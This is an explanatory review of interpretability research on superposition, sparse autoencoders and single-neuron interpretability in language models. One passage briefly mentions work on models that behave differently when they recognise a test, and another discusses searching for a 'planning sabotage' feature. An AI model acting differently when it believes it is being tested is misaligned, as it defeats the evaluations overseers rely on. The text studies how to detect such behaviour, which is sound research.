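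The failure of an approximation can also be hard to notice. On a circle, the error grows with the size of the step, so a researcher can keep the steps small, but a conversation has no such obvious measure of distance. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the factuality probe still sorted general science questions correctly at the end of the conversation about chakras. Someone who checked the probe with those questions would have concluded that it worked, even though it was scoring the false answers about chakras as the factual ones.

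## Superposition and the features that sparse autoencoders find

If every feature had a direction perpendicular to all the others, a residual stream with 4,096 entries could hold at most 4,096 features, and language models probably need many more. Superposition fits in more features by letting their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, as when legal language raised the reading for French.

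### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features. One solution is to place their directions 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. Taking the dot product of an activation with each direction gives these readings:

| Active features | Activation | Readings of 1, 2, 3 | Readings after ReLU |
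|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, each appears at half its real strength. When all three are active, the activation is the same as when none are. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on one input in 10,000.

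A more sophisticated decoder could correct the second row. If at most two features are ever active, only features 1 and 2 at full strength produce (0.5, 0.87). But the decoder would have to compare possible combinations of features, which a single dot product cannot do.

### What the toy models showed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such arrangements. Their small networks squeeze a list x of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild it:

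h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. The researchers chose how often each feature is zero and how much each one counts towards the error.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When all features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

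The error on an input with a single active feature explains the difference. If feature i is at full strength, every other feature j adds an error proportional to

ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

With ReLU, a negative dot product adds no error, as in the first row of the table, and a negative constant bⱼ can cancel small positive ones. Without ReLU, interference of either sign adds error. The arrangement of features also changed abruptly. With two features and one dimension, the best solution jumped between dropping one feature and storing the two in opposite directions.

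These experiments show that superposition can arise from ordinary training. They are weaker evidence about language models, since the networks were tiny and the researchers decided in advance what the features were. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and some researchers think superposition is the wrong explanation for why neurons are polysemantic.

### How many features fit

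In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at once. The classical answer is about k log(m/k) for a decoder that can compare combinations of features. They proved that if a single dot product must recover each feature to within a fixed error, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and no arrangement can do much better.

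The sufficient number comes from giving features directions whose dot products with one another are all below ε/k, where ε is the tolerated error. The k active features then add at most ε of interference to any reading. Random directions meet this condition once there are about k² log m dimensions.

Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log m, but doubling the number of features active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. A layer can therefore have a very large number of linearly readable features, as long as each input activates few of them. The theorem requires every combination of k features to be readable, so a model could store more if errors on rare combinations were acceptable.

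The proof also distinguishes the direction that represents a feature from the direction used to read it, the probe. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. To isolate a feature, a probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

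### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders try to recover the stored features from activations alone. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths z, and the decoder rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. If λ were zero, it could use thousands of features on every input, and if λ were very large, it would switch them all off.

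The penalty also shrinks the strengths. If x is 3 times a learned direction of length 1, the loss at strength z is (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the strength comes out as 2.5 instead of 3. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths on each input, BatchTopK fixes the total number kept across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

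A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation x perfectly, so replacing x with an edited reconstruction also deletes whatever the autoencoder missed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an edit that avoids this by adding only the change, W_dec(z′ − z), to x, where z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit.

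Many researchers also claim that the learned features are the units with which the model computes. This claim needs separate evidence, because the training objective doesn't depend on what later layers do with x. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that, as with probes, a learned feature can be informative without the model using it.

### Known features and random baselines

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder's features against, but researchers can build artificial activations from features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built them from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

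In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%. Almost all the features they recovered were the most frequent ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

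With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the test was crowded enough that the typical interference on a reading was nearly half as large as the signal. But TopK scored nearly perfectly in the easier version, which shows that the features could be found. The other designs' good reconstructions were therefore not evidence that they had found them.

The same researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while restricting parts of them to random values. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random, and another fixed the encoder. A third let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. Typical scores were:

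| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions in predicting when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of classifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute of a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline, which produced the close results on reconstruction and editing, is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With the decoder completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so learning does improve both scores to some extent.

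However, studies commonly count two learned features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. By that standard, the third baseline's features would be the same as random vectors, yet they scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. The classification test is even weaker. A fixed random decoder matched full training on it at one sparsity setting, probably because some of its 73,728 features will correlate with any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

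### Whether separate runs agree

When researchers cannot check learned features against the true ones, they can retrain the autoencoder and see whether the same features return, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, and the first group was larger.

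Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. But unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides this subspace along different axes. Something similar could happen with the circle of weekdays, since many sets of directions can cover a circle.

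More training data also makes features more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same reference feature. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features were shared after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference well before their features came close to matching. Some loosely matched pairs had unrelated descriptions, such as medical topics in one autoencoder and mathematical expressions in the other.

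Sparse autoencoders that differ in size or training data still learn many of the same directions. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, reached at most 15% in the same comparison.

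### Splitting and absorption

As an autoencoder grows, a broad feature may split into several narrower ones. A related problem is absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over the broad one's role on certain inputs. The broad feature is then silent on inputs that its description says it should cover. Peng and colleagues give a clear example for texts that begin with "a". The table shows how often each learned feature was active on three kinds of these texts:

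| Learned feature | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a", in an autoencoder with 512 features | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| "a", in one with 2,048 features | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| A separate feature for each prefix, in the same larger autoencoder | 87% | 89% | 78% |

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "begins with a" and "begins with ab" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text activates both at strength 1. Two learned features, one for each direction, would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of 1.41 to rebuild the same activation, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Absorption therefore reduces the number of active features without making reconstruction worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive feature does not mean that the information is absent.

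Peng and colleagues expect the broad features to return in larger autoencoders. They proved that if every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features, and these features combine freely enough, then no other list of the same size can express every activation with K features per input. Any shorter list would need at least twice as many on some inputs. This pushes autoencoders towards the original features. As predicted, recovery of the "a" feature first fell as the autoencoder grew and then rose again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when smaller autoencoders could use more features per input, so splitting may mostly result from too strict a limit on that number.

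The theorem assumes that the model has such a list. It also requires directions distinct enough that different small sets of features cannot produce the same activation. Barez and colleagues think the directions in language models probably overlap too much for this. Features that always occur together are another problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that reconstruction alone gives no reason to separate them.

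### Features of the activations or of the model

Even if every run found the same features, they might reflect patterns in the training text rather than how the model computes. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue this in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four features will still learn one for each combination, because then only one has to be active at a time, while separate features for colour and shape would need two.

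Sparsity doesn't always favour having one feature for each combination. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, a feature for each pair would mean nine active features, compared with six if colours and shapes had separate features. But Bushnaq and colleagues mainly argue that the sparsest description of a layer isn't necessarily the one that later layers use. In a mild real example, Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle but doesn't rotate that circle to do calendar sums.

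They also argue that a model's features need not form *any* list from which one could rebuild its activations. Imagine a model that represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional space, with a direction for each of 50 attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the direction for "elephant" to retrieve facts about elephants, and others read "furry" to predict allergies. Each animal's direction is a mixture of attribute directions, so the activation x has two complete descriptions:

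x = sum over animals of (strength × direction)

x = sum over attributes of (strength × direction)

A combined list with all 1,050 strengths would add up to 2x. Halving every strength restores x, but the strengths no longer match the values that the model's circuits use. Using only one list doesn't help much either. In the list of animals, the allergy circuit depends on up to a thousand entries, and in the list of attributes, the elephant circuit depends on fifty. Every feature in this example is a direction that a linear probe can read, so the third functional story is true of each one, even though a sparse autoencoder could not recover them all with the right strengths.

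Critics objected that this model has no separate representation of an elephant. It would represent a small pink elephant and a rabbit with exactly the same attributes identically, so the attributes seem to be the real units. Bushnaq replied that the elephant direction is still special because some circuits read it. He also expects the problem to remain even if the animals get some dimensions of their own.

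Other critics, in the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, thought that a list of features with the wrong grouping would still be very useful. A learned feature for red squares shows that the model represents both red and squares, and a researcher could recover the effect of "red" by combining the effects of red squares and red circles. The reply was that neurons also contain all the information in an inconvenient grouping, so finding the right grouping is the whole task. Interventions can help identify features that affect the output, but a direction merely close to the model's own might also affect it.

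The paper acknowledges that its argument is not conclusive, since its examples show what a model could do, not how often trained models do it. The examples do show that a sparse, accurate reconstruction need not reveal the model's own units. They also explain why methods that include later layers or the weights might do better, although the paper acknowledges that ordinary versions of those methods have similar problems.

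### Using an imperfect list

An autoencoder's list of features can be useful for exploration even if those features aren't the units the model itself uses. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can find candidate features that nobody had thought to label. One found the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Korznikov and colleagues mention earlier autoencoders that found features for DNA sequences and legal language. In the largest autoencoder trained by Peng and colleagues, features formed sensible hierarchies, such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

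Researchers can usually correct false leads in exploration by testing a candidate another way, as Kissane and colleagues did when they ablated head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small. Their conclusion about the head's two functions doesn't depend on whether the learned features were the right units. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described autoencoders as a valuable tool.

When the researcher already knows the target, simpler methods often work better than sparse autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of steering a model into a chosen language, in which a difference between average activations scored 84.5 and an autoencoder-based version scored 42.3. The two methods acted at different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap. Neel Nanda, whose team spent most of 2024 studying autoencoders, gives a similar example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.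 In work on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, the method that worked was subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another.

Autoencoders are much less reliable for showing that a model does *not* represent something. In the artificial data they missed mainly the rare features, and absorption can leave a broad feature inactive on the inputs that matter. A researcher who searches the list for a feature such as "planning sabotage" and finds one has a hypothesis to test, but finding none is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

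## Whether single neurons have one job

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a model's own neurons seemed unreadable. Neurons would otherwise be convenient units of explanation because they are already part of the network. Nobody has to train a second model to find them or wonder whether another training run would have found different ones. In late 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

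### How the one-neuron, one-concept story lost support

A well-known polysemantic neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The same year, a paper published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studied a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. On an interpretability scale that went up to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median score for sampled features from the paper's autoencoder was 12.

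Many people came to use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably. Polysemanticity is an observation: someone looks at what activates a neuron and sees several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for it, and the essay gives others. Suppose a layer has to multiply two numbers, x and y. It can do so with the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A layer can multiply x and y by using the identity xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)². For x = 3 and y = 1, this gives 4 − 1 = 3. Some neurons in such a layer respond to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would conclude that each neuron responds to two unrelated things, although the layer has only two features to represent and more than enough neurons to represent them separately.

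Nonlinearly represented features and memorised codes with no meaningful parts could also make neurons look polysemantic. A comment on the essay adds that the labeller may not know the concept a neuron tracks. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics might see a neuron respond to warm gases and to two gases mixing, and call it polysemantic when it tracks entropy. The essay still attributes a substantial share of polysemanticity to superposition, but a neuron that looks polysemantic is not by itself evidence of superposition.

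### Goodfire's case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejects the old view, which he helped establish. He argues that he and Chris Olah misread the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019 they found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination, and he knows of no second published example.

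That model, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several specific ones. If a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated things in one neuron, the small versions' neurons should have responded to more unrelated things, not to broader concepts.

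This is good evidence against one explanation of messy neurons in image classifiers. It also implies that whether single neurons have one job depends on the architecture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an even older image model, neurons account for less of the network than principal components do and are harder for people to understand.

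For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", because a neuron in a gated layer can do different things depending on the sign. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks much of what looks like polysemanticity develops from a single original function. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

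In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers to zero on each run, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what activates each neuron and what its output affects, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

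AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which were tested in three ways. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based only on the description, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Finally, the agents wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The last test is harder to pass by accident than the first, because a description that merely summarised the corpus would give little help in writing text that produces stronger activations.

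Cammarata and most of his co-authors on the companion paper work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in networks being interpretable. This is a reason to give extra weight to research from outside the company.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both, but someone who read only the texts that activate it would probably call it polysemantic. An existing automatic description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

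The neuron is also a real example of the sign problem in gated layers. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds "John" by subtracting its value vector.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted the vectors that neurons add using the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens accounts for what later layers do, unlike Geva and colleagues' direct use of the unembedding matrix. It estimates how a small change in the stream at one layer would affect the words the model is about to produce, and averages this estimate over many positions in text. Anthropic noted in October that some positions contribute very noisy estimates that corrupt the average, so the readings for some neurons may be wrong.

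Shone and Dunlap tested three objections to neurons, partly by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers:

- **Unrelated concepts.** In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.
- **Changing meanings.** Earlier work suggested that each layer represents concepts in its own way, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. A neuron's output in fact kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
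- **Scattered facts.** Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be distributed and still readable.

The result about facts helps explain how neurons can be shared among facts without being polysemantic. Garcia and colleagues' capacity argument, covered in the discussion of MLP memories, implies that trained models must share neurons in this way. A neuron whose only job is to add "John" can contribute to facts about a Gospel, a piece of software and several kings, and each fact would then lie in a combination of neurons.

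The 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron adds "at once". A neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. Even a perfect account of what a neuron adds leaves out what activates it, which is the other half of a functional story. In the invented "dangerous *and* in English" example, the researcher understood the component's output but not what activated it. Similarly, someone who knows that a neuron adds "John" can understand its part in an answer, but would be wrong to treat its activity as a sign that the text is about the Bible.

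Neurons seem to be decent but not outstanding detectors. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by both their triggers and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, their outputs worked about as well as vectors from trained methods.

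### Circuits made of neurons

Readable neurons would be of limited use if every behaviour depended on most of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the model should continue with "are" or "is", and measured the gap between the scores of the two verbs. From 300 pairs they ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this gap. On 40 new pairs, they kept the top neurons and replaced the rest with their averages. The result was

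faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with all averages) / (gap in the full model − gap with all averages)

If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron averaged and 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. When only the circuit is averaged, the result of the same formula should be near zero. If it isn't, neurons outside the circuit can do the job too.

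About 200 neurons, counting a neuron at two token positions as two, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. That is roughly as few units as with autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of the MLP layer's output. Those coordinates have no special status, while the function σ acts on each neuron separately. Switching from output coordinates to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

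Another experiment used questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons corresponded to steps such as finding the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. A small circuit is easier to inspect, but its size doesn't show that each neuron in it has only one job. A neuron that matters for predicting "are" may do something unrelated in a recipe, and a test made up of four sentence templates could not detect that.

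Another comparison suggests that learned features and neurons are often the same thing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 public transcoders, which are related to autoencoders and learn to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active features at a time. It defines a "neuron feature" as one whose read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron, with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. Neuron features were a minority of all features but around half of the active ones in late layers, and they were much rarer in early layers.

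Neuron features were also more reproducible. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a strong match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features reliably correspond to something in the model. This conclusion fits their largest transcoder less well. Of its million features, 22,000 had a match in another run, but only 10,500 of those were neuron features. More than half of the reproducible features were therefore something else, perhaps combinations of neurons or patterns in the text.

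Learned features matched specific two-word phrases clearly better than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 phrases and, for each, found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase 75.6% of the time. For neurons this almost never happened, even though they did very well on the usual classification score, so a neuron can evidently score well without representing the phrase at all. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the rate for neurons was 20.1%.

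### Who decides what counts as one thing

The estimate that 90% of poles have one main job depends on how broadly one defines a job. Geva and colleagues' annotators usually found several patterns per neuron, but someone using a broader definition might have merged some of them. Cammarata acknowledges that the share changes with the threshold for weak activations and with choices such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. Among the strong activations he has studied most closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are non-arbitrary, but his samples are small.

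He thinks the exact number matters little, and that the important question is why things share a neuron. If "diy" and "do it yourself" share one because the second grew out of the first, the grouping makes sense and a researcher may be able to predict it. If cats and cars share one only because they rarely appear together, nobody could guess the second from the first. This difference is real but hard to judge, because people are good at thinking of connections after they have seen both items. Geva and colleagues' annotators found some concepts even in random vectors.

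A fairer test would fix the description before anyone looks at the remaining activations, then check which new texts it predicts. Tigges and colleagues' tests are closer to this than Cammarata's audit, and they also compare neurons with random directions. Defining a mode by its circuit also reduces the problem, because two texts then belong to the same mode if the same components drive the neuron and use its output. But someone must still decide how similar two circuits have to be to count as the same.

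Other careful studies have found less support for the idea that single neurons have one job. Balogh could name the jobs of 27 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small but classed the other 3,040 or so as entangled. GPT-2 is an old and small model, and Balogh was looking for particular control functions, so this does not refute an estimate for Qwen3-32B, but it does suggest that such estimates shouldn't be carried over from one model to another. Depth may also matter. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) probed seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that early layers represent many features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers contain some neurons that seem dedicated to a single feature.

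### Weak activations

Both Goodfire texts focus on the strongest activations, where neurons most appear to have one job. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. In Cammarata's examples, weaker activations occur on inputs that match the neuron's main subject less closely but are still related to it. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

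Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B. On texts from the top of each unit's activation range, neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features. On texts from across the whole range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores. The neurons' weaker activations formed several clusters, each of which made sense by itself. A transcoder feature that matches a neuron typically fires about a third as often, so it seems to keep only one part of the neuron's activity.

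Two results suggest that the weak activations are not harmless noise that researchers can ignore. Ye and colleagues found that the ten strongest neurons left most of the variation in a middle layer's output unexplained. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons of Gemma 3 4B, about 50 per token, the error in the layer's output was larger than if they had replaced the output with a constant average, and the model's predictions got much worse.

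After one linear map was trained to correct the reduced output, the predictions were better than the transcoder's, though the corrected output still matched the original less closely than the transcoder's did. The paper infers that the strong activations already contain most of what the model needs. That seems right for average text, but the map had to learn the correction from data, so what is missing might still matter on unusual text.

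In 2022, Anthropic researchers replaced a network's activation function with a softmax linear unit, which made many more neurons understandable with little or no loss of performance. They also found evidence that the change might be hiding other features and making them even harder to interpret. Selecting only strong activations could similarly make neurons seem easier to understand while hiding other features, even though it doesn't alter the network.

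### Random text is an easy comparison

The 95% accuracy in predicting when a neuron fires is less impressive than it sounds because the judge only had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text. Suppose a neuron responds only to basketball injuries but is described as "basketball". A judge using that description would do very well, since hardly any random passage mentions basketball. Passages about basketball in which nobody gets hurt would expose the error, because the judge would wrongly predict that the neuron fires.

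When a neuron rarely fires strongly, most of a judge's positive predictions can also be wrong, even if the judge is usually right. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would probably identify the one real case but also raise about 50 false alarms, so roughly 98% of its positive predictions would be wrong.

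A baseline that is too weak can make almost any method look successful. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a brain-imaging study in which standard methods appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They warn that interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For example, Ye and colleagues' random networks scored almost as well as real neurons when a model had to predict activity from a description. The simulation test and the texts that push a neuron beyond its usual range therefore support Goodfire's descriptions better than the 95% does.

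The choice of test set also matters, because a description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text, such as web pages, may not predict it on other inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, would like to see the same experiments on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings known to confuse models, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt.

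### What a small rise in loss can hide

Loss is an average over many tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, and deleting its weak activations raises loss from 2 to 4.9 on 2% of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by only 2.9%, but the probability of the right answer on the affected tokens has typically dropped from about 14% to 0.7%. If those tokens are the steps of a proof or the key lines of a program, the model may have lost an important ability.

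The figure could also have come from slight damage to every token, and the average alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Tigges and colleagues report only modest effects on capabilities, but part of their paper covers restoring reasoning by bringing back "double-negative" activations, presumably those in which both of a gated neuron's matches are negative. This suggests that reasoning was more sensitive to the deletions than average loss was.

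Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposes expressing a rise in loss as an equivalent reduction in the computing power used for training. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made it predict about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Those numbers don't apply to Goodfire's experiment, and Neel Nanda replied that the right conversion is usually hard to find. The idea still helps show how large a rise in loss is. If loss fell in proportion to computing power raised to −0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to training with over 40% less computing power.

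The same measure gives a different impression across models. In an informal study, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token. Within every family of ordinary, or dense, models, larger ones needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up:

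| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's 7.8% also looks low next to these shares, partly because Tigges and colleagues didn't count a shared expert that processes every token. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but left the shared expert intact. If it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same loss.

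In two other mixture-of-experts models, the study found that neurons looked selective largely because each expert receives similar tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The team has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

A need for 286,000 neurons per token is compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200. Their circuits only have to preserve the choice between two verbs while everything else stays at its average, whereas the 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's whole prediction for arbitrary text. Even if each neuron has one job and only a small percentage of neurons are needed, a complete explanation of a single token could still be far too long for anyone to read.

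### Superposition in the stream instead of the neurons

Superposition would not disappear if each neuron had one job. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that models at or near full capacity compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in the neurons.

One of Linsefors's reasons is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. With 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 entries and four times as many neurons in each layer, more than 500,000 neurons have to write to the same 4,096 dimensions. She also argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the superposition saved.

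Linsefors's remaining reason is an empirical result from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper she co-authored with Bushnaq, Braun and others. The paper splits a model's weights into simple parts, few of which the model needs on any one input. It found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. One would expect more parts than neurons if the layers were computing more things than they have neurons. But the count would also be low if the method missed rare parts.

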